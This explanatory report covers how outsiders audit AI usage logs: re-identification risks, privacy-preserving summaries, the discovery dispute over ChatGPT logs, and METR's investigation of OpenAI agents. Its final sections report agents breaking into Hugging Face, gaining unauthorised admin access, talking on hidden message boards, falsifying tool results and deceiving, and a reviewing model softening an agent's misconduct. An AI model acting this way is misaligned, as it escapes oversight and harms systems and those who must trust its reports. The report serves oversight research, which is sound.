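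These figures overstate the risk to an average chatbot user, because everyone in the sample had a public profile. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found convincing matches for 43, or 3.4%. At that rate, a million chats would produce 34,000 such matches. Wrong matches can also do harm, because they attribute one person's words to another.

### Rewriting the text

Redaction software can protect people better if it also changes the clues that could identify them. When Wen and Li had a language model replace identifying facts with plausible false ones, the average accuracy of models trying to identify the people fell to 34.2%. Some of these models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the person.

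Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried a more careful method called AURA. It masks phrases that could help a web search and generates several replacements for each. It then chooses the replacement that reveals least about the person and, among equally safe ones, the one that keeps the most useful content. The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they had matched to people. After Presidio's redaction, the three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. After redaction with AURA's main versions, they identified between zero and seven.

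AURA kept 72% to 76% of the links between interviewees' backgrounds and what they said, which may be enough for a study of how scientists use AI. AURA is much less suitable for investigating a single decision. In the recruitment example, the evidence of a mistake is the mismatch between "twelve years" in the application and the 2 in the tool call. If a program changed "twelve years" to "several years", the mistake would be harder to see. If it inserted a false number, the copy could hide a real error or introduce a false one. An organisation that releases rewritten text needs to label it so that nobody mistakes it for a quotation.

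### Summaries instead of chats

Because redacted text can still identify people, some companies release only summaries of many chats. Anthropic introduced its system for this in *Clio* (2024) and now calls it Anthropic Insights. A language model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few chats or users. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for private information.

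An outsider who sees only a model's descriptions of chats can't check whether the chats support them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how these descriptions can mislead. If a question asks what went wrong in each chat and has no option for "nothing", the model will find a fault in chats that were fine. Descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so ordinary legal information may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same chats group them differently, so Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

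For Keller's question, a summary might show that thousands of people ask about deadlines for employment claims, but not whether the chatbot's answers were right. Someone could set the system to check that too, but a language model would grade the answers, probably one from the same company as the chatbot, and nobody outside could read the chats to check the grades.

Researchers also disagree about how well the system protects users. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from summaries that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic health chats in tests with a local copy of the original system. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too impractical to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did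 not rule out their attack, and that access for outside researchers makes it more plausible. They did not attack Anthropic's live system or real users, so their rate doesn't measure how often real summaries leak.

### Differential privacy

The protections in Clio depend on language models removing private details reliably. Differential privacy replaces this with a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. In its simplest form, the rule compares two logs, D and D′, that differ by a single chat. A calculation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

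Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so including Keller's chat can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely as it would be without it. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn little about whether her chat was in the log or what it contained.

To count wrong deadlines under this rule, the company adds a random number to the true count before publishing it. With ε at 0.5 and the most common method, the random number is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. This makes almost no difference to a count of 20,000, but it makes the published result useless if the true count is four, as it might be for one small employer. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. After ten such counts, the total is 5 and the limit has risen from 1.65 to about 148.

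*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chats, which the Clio paper had described as difficult because the descriptions contain so much text. The system extracts keywords from the chats, then uses differentially private calculations to group the chats and release information about them. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes applying the system to requests to generate and edit images, with added multiple-choice questions about each conversation. The privacy guarantee holds even if a language model leaves a name among the keywords. But it covers individual conversations, so a person who mentions the same illness in 50 chats has weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

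The random noise makes it harder for auditors to detect small manipulations. If a company publishes a count of 212 and an investigator later finds 207 cases in the source log, either noise or manipulation could explain the gap. Differential privacy also hides rare events by design, including the single wrongful rejection that an applicant wants to prove.

### Queries that the log's holder runs

An auditor can also send a question to the company that has the log and receive only the answer. In the recruitment example, the auditor could write a program that compares the years of experience in each application with the number the agent sent to the scoring tool. The vendor would run the program on its unredacted source log and return the number of mismatches. This avoids the errors that redaction introduces, because the program can read every name and date. The auditor still has to trust the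 vendor to run the program on all the records, and can't see whether the program misread unusual applications.

Anthropic tested a version of this arrangement in 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Anthropic Insights and gave the teams the summaries and counts. The teams could publish unfavourable findings, but they could not read any of the conversations.

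The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which contain less casual and creative use. Anthropic admits such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. It withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had made the results misleading.

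Anthropic also decided which results to remove and gave the teams brief reasons. In each study, it altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups it reviewed, which covered about 3% to 4% of the conversations. Some of these groups described how users had evaded Claude's safeguards. It is sensible to keep that information from the public, but an auditor of those safeguards would particularly want to see it. The studies also excluded business accounts and API customers, so they would not have covered a recruitment agent built on Claude.

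Cryptographic proofs can connect an answer or a redacted copy to a particular log, but they can't show that the auditor asked the right question. Reading a small sample of originals can help. Suppose the vendor reports mismatches in 0.2% of applications, and an expert bound to confidentiality reads 500 applications chosen at random. The expert should find about one mismatch. If there are ten, chance is not a plausible explanation, and either the program or the vendor's report is wrong.

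## What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over ChatGPT logs?

A vendor can refuse to let an outside expert read original applications, and an auditor will then usually need a court order to see them. The New York Times and other news publishers obtained several such orders against OpenAI for millions of ChatGPT conversations. By June 2024 they had asked for the chats, but they did not receive a usable copy until January 2026.

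The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. The *Daily News* and seven sister papers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept filed similar suits, and a federal court in New York now handles the cases together. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, that ChatGPT sometimes repeats passages word for word (regurgitation), and that it fetches news pages from the web to answer questions (grounding). An expert can look for copied articles in the training data, but only the chat logs show what ChatGPT gave its users. OpenAI says regurgitation is rare and its training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

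Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes over evidence in the case. A party that disagrees with her can object to District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides.

### Preserving deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to stop OpenAI from routinely deleting chats. OpenAI replied that it had no existing technology for keeping only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work, so the choice was to preserve nearly everything or let the deletions continue. At a hearing that month it objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing privacy laws and its users' wishes.

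On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Judge Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not bring back chats OpenAI had already erased.

Wang refused to reconsider three days later, and Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might have used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. For example, someone who had used it to read paywalled articles might hear about the lawsuit and delete the chat. If such users deleted more chats than others did, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than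 it was. Neither judge had figures on which users deleted which chats.

On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September, although the company had to keep the chats it had already set aside.

### 120 million chats or 20 million

The most detailed account of the negotiations is in News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions of 9 July 2026. It presents their side, but it quotes OpenAI's letters and sworn statements at length. It shows that in July 2025 the publishers wanted a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. (OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion.) OpenAI offered 20 million. It kept old chats in compressed form, and argued that every extra record would add to the burden of retrieving, unpacking and de-identifying them.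 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, estimated that de-identifying 20 million would take three to four weeks.

Both samples were large enough to measure an overall rate. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats contained relevant material, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in the smaller sample and 1,200 to 7,200 in the larger one. Sample size matters more for finer questions, such as how one newspaper fared from month to month. At the lower estimate, the smaller sample would contain about eight relevant chats for each of the 24 months, divided among five groups of publishers, which is too few to say much about any one newspaper.

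The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

### Search hits or every chat

In October 2025 OpenAI proposed handing over only the chats in the sample that its searches identified as potentially relevant. One search method was n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article. The publishers accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement. OpenAI said that when it offered the sample, it had assumed the parties would narrow it before anyone outside the company saw it.

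Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) argued from the publishers' own estimate that at least 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to the case. It said no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. It also pointed out that the Times had resisted producing 82,150 logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, arguing that this would be disproportionate. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "a pretext".

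Wang denied the request on 2 December. She held that chats without any of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with the originals. Search hits can't show either of these. They also include only what the search was designed to find, so they could easily miss a close paraphrase of an article, or an invented article that ChatGPT attributed to the Times.

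OpenAI later needed the irrelevant chats itself to calculate how often ChatGPT regurgitated text verbatim. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* reported that its expert had found 24 cases in the sample of 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012%. If OpenAI had handed over only search hits, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI for both the count and the total.

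Wang accepted that the concern for users' privacy was sincere. She relied on three protections: the parties had reduced tens of billions of chats to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify them, and a protective order limited who could see them and for what purpose. OpenAI had a serious objection to de-identification, because the process it had planned would remove names and similar identifiers but leave in medical details, confidential source code and trading strategies. The earlier research on anonymised interviews found that such details can be enough to identify someone, so much of the protection had to come from the protective order.

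In her December decision, Wang also questioned why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it intended to produce only part of it. She wrote that the company had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some unexplained reason, and that "neither bode well for OpenAI."

OpenAI took its objection to Stein, writing that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of a case (OpenAI, 2025). Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He considered the privacy interest in ChatGPT conversations weaker than that in the wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and the company kept them in the normal course of business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that he also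 rejected the search proposal, noting that OpenAI had cited no case that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

### The comparison with Concord v. Anthropic

Wang's November order drew on *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In that case, Anthropic handed over five million prompt-output pairs, each made up of one user message and the model's reply, without first filtering them for relevance.

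The case shows that an AI company can hand over a large unfiltered sample, but it is weak authority for forcing one to. According to OpenAI's letter, Anthropic had offered the five million pairs voluntarily, so Judge Susan van Keulen never had to decide whether she could order unfiltered production over a company's objection. OpenAI also wrote that the publishers had stopped defending that use of the case by mid-November. Wang's December decision has a stronger basis because it explains why the other chats were relevant.

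The two samples also differed in that OpenAI's contained whole conversations, while Anthropic's contained single prompt-and-response pairs, which OpenAI's lawyers compared to conversation fragments. If the average chat had four exchanges, OpenAI's 20 million chats would contain 80 million pairs, 16 times as many as Anthropic handed over. A whole chat also exposes more about a person, who may mention an illness in one message, an employer in the next and a home town in a third.

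For someone investigating copying, though, a single prompt-and-reply pair can leave out the most important evidence. A user who asks for an article one paragraph at a time may obtain all of it in ten replies. An investigator who came across one of those replies in a random sample of pairs would think it minor, and would need the whole conversation to see that the user had obtained the full article.

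### 19 billion redactions

OpenAI produced the 20 million chats on 15 December 2025. Software had made over 19 billion redactions in them, or about 950 per chat. If each redaction covered one word, the average chat would have nearly two pages of masked text. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang used a count of 15.4 million logs, which gives over 1,200 redactions each, and asked OpenAI's lawyers how that could have happened.

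They replied that OpenAI had "augmented" an AI redaction tool. OpenAI had announced this plan in its November letter, saying it would try to remove more if the court insisted on every chat, because its usual process assumed that outsiders would receive only a relevant subset. It described the result as "intentionally robust". Wang told OpenAI's lawyers that the company had added "additional layers of redactions to the point that the data is unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

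Both sides have some merit. A company that must release millions of private conversations has good reason to mask too much, since a leaked diagnosis could harm a user, while a missing newspaper name would harm only the company's opponent. That is also why OpenAI should not have chosen the redaction settings alone, because the masks that protected users also made evidence against the company harder to find.

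OpenAI supplied a version of the logs with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The publishers allege that it still masks many of their names and web domains. Anyone would search for these first, because a link to nytimes.com in a reply is the simplest sign that ChatGPT drew on a Times page. Masking other names could also hide copied text, since news articles mention many people and places. If a redaction tool masks one name in the middle of a 29-word passage, it leaves two runs of about 14 words, and a search for 20 matching words in a row would miss the passage.

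The publishers also say this version arrived a week before the period for gathering facts ended. But other dates in their motion put the end in late February, which would have given them about five weeks, still a short time to study 20 million chats.

### Another 88 million chats

Soon after receiving the second version, the publishers learned more about two other collections of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled them for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, was questioned about the project in late January 2026, and the publishers asked for the chats three days later.

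OpenAI opposed the request, telling the court that the collections were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample. Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March to produce them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that Monaco "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" his questioning. She let the publishers question him again in April. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off a decision on sanctions.

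These chats predate OpenAI's filter for blocking regurgitation, so they might show how often ChatGPT repeated articles without it. But according to the publishers, neither collection contains any chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so they can't replace the sample of 20 million as evidence of grounding.

The publishers emphasize that OpenAI had already de-identified the 78 million chats by June 2023, long before it spent months preparing the smaller sample. But in the March order, Wang told the parties to agree on a protocol "to de-identify such logs", so OpenAI's internal de-identification may not have been good enough for release to outsiders. OpenAI's lawyers had similarly said in February that giving data to anyone outside the company required a separate process.

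In May 2026 OpenAI said that the 78 million chats had been available since April 2025 on a computer it had set up for the publishers' experts to inspect training data. The publishers reply that OpenAI either had not noticed this or had buried the chats there while telling the court that handing them over would violate users' privacy. On either account, the publishers could have had access to the largest collection for a year without knowing what it was. A company can give an auditor access to a file without enough information to recognise it. In March 2025 OpenAI had told the publishers that it had no documentation "detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs".

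### What the publishers allege

The publishers' July 2026 motion makes three main accusations, which OpenAI denies. One is that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the preservation order. The publishers say that over a million of the chats selected for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI prepared it, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion gives the total replaced as over two million chats, or 10% of the sample, but the two figures add up to only about 1.7 million, or 9%.

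These replacements probably had little effect on the regurgitation rate. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, 1.7 million chats would contain about two cases. Even if the missing chats had contained ten times as many cases as average, the original sample would have had about 43 cases instead of 24, which is still a tiny rate. The effect on grounding could be greater, since the publishers say the changes left too few chats in which ChatGPT used the web. Readers can't check this claim because the expert's figures are blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

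The replacements also can't correct for chats that never had a chance to enter the sample. The publishers allege that OpenAI erased billions of temporary and user-deleted chats and nearly all records of API requests. They also allege that it made tens of billions more chats unsearchable by compressing them. Compression is less serious than deletion because OpenAI could still decompress the chats, as it did for the sample.

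The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search chat logs. Monaco swore in May 2025 that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content, and that building one would be slow and expensive. The publishers say that OpenAI had already searched its Project Giraffe collections and looked through API records for the examples in the Times's complaint. They conclude that it could have searched the logs each month before deleting them.

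The statements may be less contradictory than they appear. Searching 78 million chats that engineers have already prepared is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But a company that has done the smaller task should tell a court so, especially when the court is relying on the company's account of what is possible to decide what to preserve. Monaco's April 2026 testimony would help settle the point, but most of it is redacted in the public court documents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

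The publishers' third accusation is that OpenAI redacted the sample to make it useless while running down the time for gathering evidence.

The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, while still letting them use it to show how ChatGPT works. They also ask the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding and regurgitation, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, to tell the jury about the finding, and to award them costs. Under the federal rules on lost electronic data, a court can tell a jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Milder measures require only that the loss harmed the opponent's case.

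### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI opposed the publishers' sanctions motion in August 2026. Moreno (2026) reports its argument that it did not violate the preservation order or misrepresent its ability to search for copyrighted material. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". The company says it devoted "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" to one of the largest and most complex productions of evidence in American history. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards the conduct at issue as routine in a heavily contested case and accuses the publishers of mischaracterising events.

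In earlier filings and statements, OpenAI said that users had chosen to delete many of the chats it deleted, or had typed them in temporary mode, and that it had promised those users deletion. It told the court in February 2026 that Project Giraffe was "trying to answer a different question" from the publishers', though its lawyer conceded that the two were closely related. It has also argued consistently since early 2025 that, for privacy reasons, no one should read the conversations of people who have no part in the lawsuit. A spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

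An earlier dispute gives reason to be cautious about claims of destroyed evidence. In November 2024 the publishers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' search results from a computer used to inspect training data. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested a change to the machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the publishers only had to run the searches again. OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting records of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

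| Issue | The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's position | What the court has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after 13 May 2025 | OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order | It did not violate the order | In February 2026 Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue"; no finding of a violation |
| Ability to search the logs | OpenAI denied an ability that it had already used | It did not misrepresent its ability | No finding of deception; Wang found Monaco unprepared at his first deposition |
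| Redactions | OpenAI masked so much that the evidence was useless | It masked heavily to protect users after losing the argument for a smaller production | Wang called the first version "unusable" at a hearing |
| 78 million chats | OpenAI concealed them for two years | They were available for inspection from April 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them |

The court had apparently not decided the motion by early December 2026. PPC Land reports that in September the publishers asked for judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft alone, because they consider those claims against OpenAI premature until the court rules on sanctions.

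### How far the sample can be trusted

OpenAI cites the publishers' experts as well as its own to argue that regurgitation is rare. According to its brief, the publishers' experts also found very low rates in the logs, from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and the *Daily News* group. The experts largely agree here, but they all depended on data that OpenAI had prepared. If a mask hid a passage from one expert's search, it probably hid it from the others too. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the searches were sound, but much weaker evidence that the sample was sound.

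Tests that don't use the logs are a better check. OpenAI's expert gave its models prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in over 68,000 outputs. The publishers' experts tried to force regurgitation with more than 250 million prompts, some sent to models the public can't use. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. These results make it unlikely that the deleted chats were full of copied articles, so the publishers are requesting a finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation that would go well beyond the surviving evidence. The tests provide little evidence about grounding, in which ChatGPT reads the article while answering.

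A low rate can still mean a large number of cases. With 24 cases, chance alone leaves a range of about 15 to 36. At the central figure, every ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 regurgitations. Whether that is negligible is a legal question.

### Auditing a company that prepares its own evidence

OpenAI decided how to store the chats, replaced the missing ones, built the redaction tool and described what its systems could search. The publishers could challenge each decision only after seeing its effects, and OpenAI had most of the information they needed to do so. An auditor in that position can't easily tell an obstructive company from a cautious or disorganised one, since all three may produce late, incomplete and heavily redacted files.

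Some of these problems were avoidable, whatever OpenAI's motives were. If OpenAI had copied the selected chats to separate storage on the day they were drawn, later deletions could not have changed the sample. If it had sent the publishers 1,000 redacted chats as a trial, they would have seen the excessive masking within hours, before the software had processed 20 million. A neutral expert with access to the unredacted chats could have run both sides' searches and reported how many results the redacted copy missed. That would also have answered much of OpenAI's privacy objection, because the publishers' lawyers would have needed to read only the matching chats and a random sample of the rest.

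The publishers eventually got the data because a judge could order it and they could afford to keep asking. The New York Times alone has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. An auditor of the recruitment vendor would not have that budget and usually could not turn to a judge, so its contract would have to specify the sampling method, the redaction rules and a trial batch before the vendor extracted any records.

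## What can outside auditors and investigators see?

An auditor without a court order sees only what the company agrees to show. The recruitment vendor might let an auditor try out its agent, read some transcripts, search the whole log or question its staff, and it could call any one of these an independent audit.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | In the recruitment example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
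|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age | How the current version responds | What the agent did to a real applicant in May |
| Reading selected transcripts | Following 150 runs from application to recommendation | What happened in those runs, such as a 2 sent instead of a 12 | How common it was, unless the selection was random |
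| Searching all logs | Comparing every application with its tool call | How often errors occur, whom they affect, and cases nobody reported | Why people made their decisions; anything the software didn't log |
| Interviewing staff | Asking who wrote the hiring criteria and who saw the complaints | Reasons, context and the meaning of the log's fields | Whether the answers are right, unless records confirm them |

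What an auditor can conclude from transcripts depends mostly on who picked them. If the auditor draws 150 at random and finds no misreadings, the true error rate is probably below 2%, because at 2% a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. If the vendor picks the 150, the same result shows only that the vendor has at least 150 transcripts without misreadings.

Interviews can fill gaps in the logs, but people's estimates may differ greatly from what the records show. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because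 the polls asked about individual speed rather than the company's overall progress. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

Auditors can answer some questions only by running an experiment. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Reading old logs would probably not have revealed these, because a log of what a monitor caught doesn't show what it would miss. METR recommends that outsiders studying unreleased models get access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to an employee's. An auditor with that access could use all four methods and run tests as well.

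### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes their terms of access.

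OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August after they asked how it had put the data together, and again for 15 and 16 August after they pointed out gaps. In total, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the behaviour. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The published findings therefore describe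 the agents' behaviour in detail but provide very little evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the company's internal software store, which the agents had used to exchange messages, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The period excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that an OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, so the excluded weeks may include the company's first chance to intervene.

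The evidence did not cover those 18 days evenly. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July while repairing a security hole, and it attests that this erased all the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so nearly all their evidence came from about seven days. OpenAI had an ordinary reason for the repair, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. But evidence could be lost the same way in any incident where engineers fix a system before anyone has copied its records.

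### Who chose the records

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's databases themselves, so OpenAI's staff extracted the records they asked for. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

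On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search helps reconstruct an attack, but it tends to miss agents that used the board for other purposes. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts it had found by searching for the board's location. About a hundred of the earlier transcripts were not in this larger set, so each search missed runs that the other had found.

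The wider search changed the investigators' conclusions. In a post that Jackson and Ford quote, Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of the events and the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back a third time, the public would have received an account based on the 285.

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Outside testers can usually query a model but have no logs. These investigators could read the reasons the agents had written down, but couldn't test whether different instructions would change the model's behavior.

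Several facts the investigators relied on came only from OpenAI, and METR marks these with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested".

| Question | What the investigators checked | What OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover the agents that used the main board? | They traced 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity | How it had searched for the transcripts |
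| Had anyone at OpenAI cut text from the transcripts? | They noticed no sign of it | The transcripts were unredacted |
| Did the agents exchange many messages elsewhere in the software store? | They did not examine this carefully, but saw nothing to contradict OpenAI | The main board held at least 95% of the messages |
| Did anything important happen between 26 June and 6 July? | They read one transcript from before the replacement | They were missing no critical steps |
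| When did each action take place? | They reconstructed the times and tested their method on 20 exact ones | It could not recover all the exact times with the time and computing power available |

The check on the 100 messages is the most persuasive of these because it compares two separate records. Many transcripts were still missing small parts, and METR estimates that the set contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With 100 messages, the margin of error at that rate is about six percentage points.

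### An OpenAI model as the reader

Three people could not have read these 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. If all the transcripts were that long, reading them would take about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked it where they could, but found both the records and the analysis hard to interpret, and Greenblatt, half joking, called the result a "slop-vestigation". One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

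GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the activity. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents had approved the action. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have recognised one. Some of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had falsified.

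These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A simple program can recount the entries on the board, but findings about why agents joined the attack depend much more on which passages Sol selected and how it summarised them. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own machines, could have reread a sample without sending confidential text to a competitor. It would have made its own mistakes, but the investigators could have looked closely at the passages where the two models disagreed.

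### What OpenAI could redact

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. In return, METR stated in a redaction summary on the first page that, unless the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

OpenAI could therefore still have removed a lot. The statement guarantees a note only where a missing passage mattered to the conclusions, and METR decides what mattered. The notes in the text show several kinds of removal. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred extracts from reasoning traces, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained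 and used. Its reason in each case was to protect intellectual property.

Redaction statements cover only text that an auditor wrote and the company removed. A company can also keep a fact out of a report by setting the investigation's dates to exclude it or by never supplying the record. METR's list of questions outside the investigation's scope is therefore as important to a reader as the redaction statement on the first page.

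OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the specific claims and still suspect that OpenAI's comments made the wording milder.

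METR has sometimes given readers more detail about what was redacted from its reports. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a staff member, Lucas Sato, listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and background on an interim report. Sato added that none had affected the conclusions. With a list like this, readers can at least judge whether that kind of material would have mattered to them.

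### The comparison with air accidents

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with letting outsiders in, and call the investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But they object that OpenAI, which had financial and institutional interests in the result, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra, one of the three investigators, also argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer data or invite investigators.

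In a *Guardian* article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. It would be modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. An AI equivalent could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

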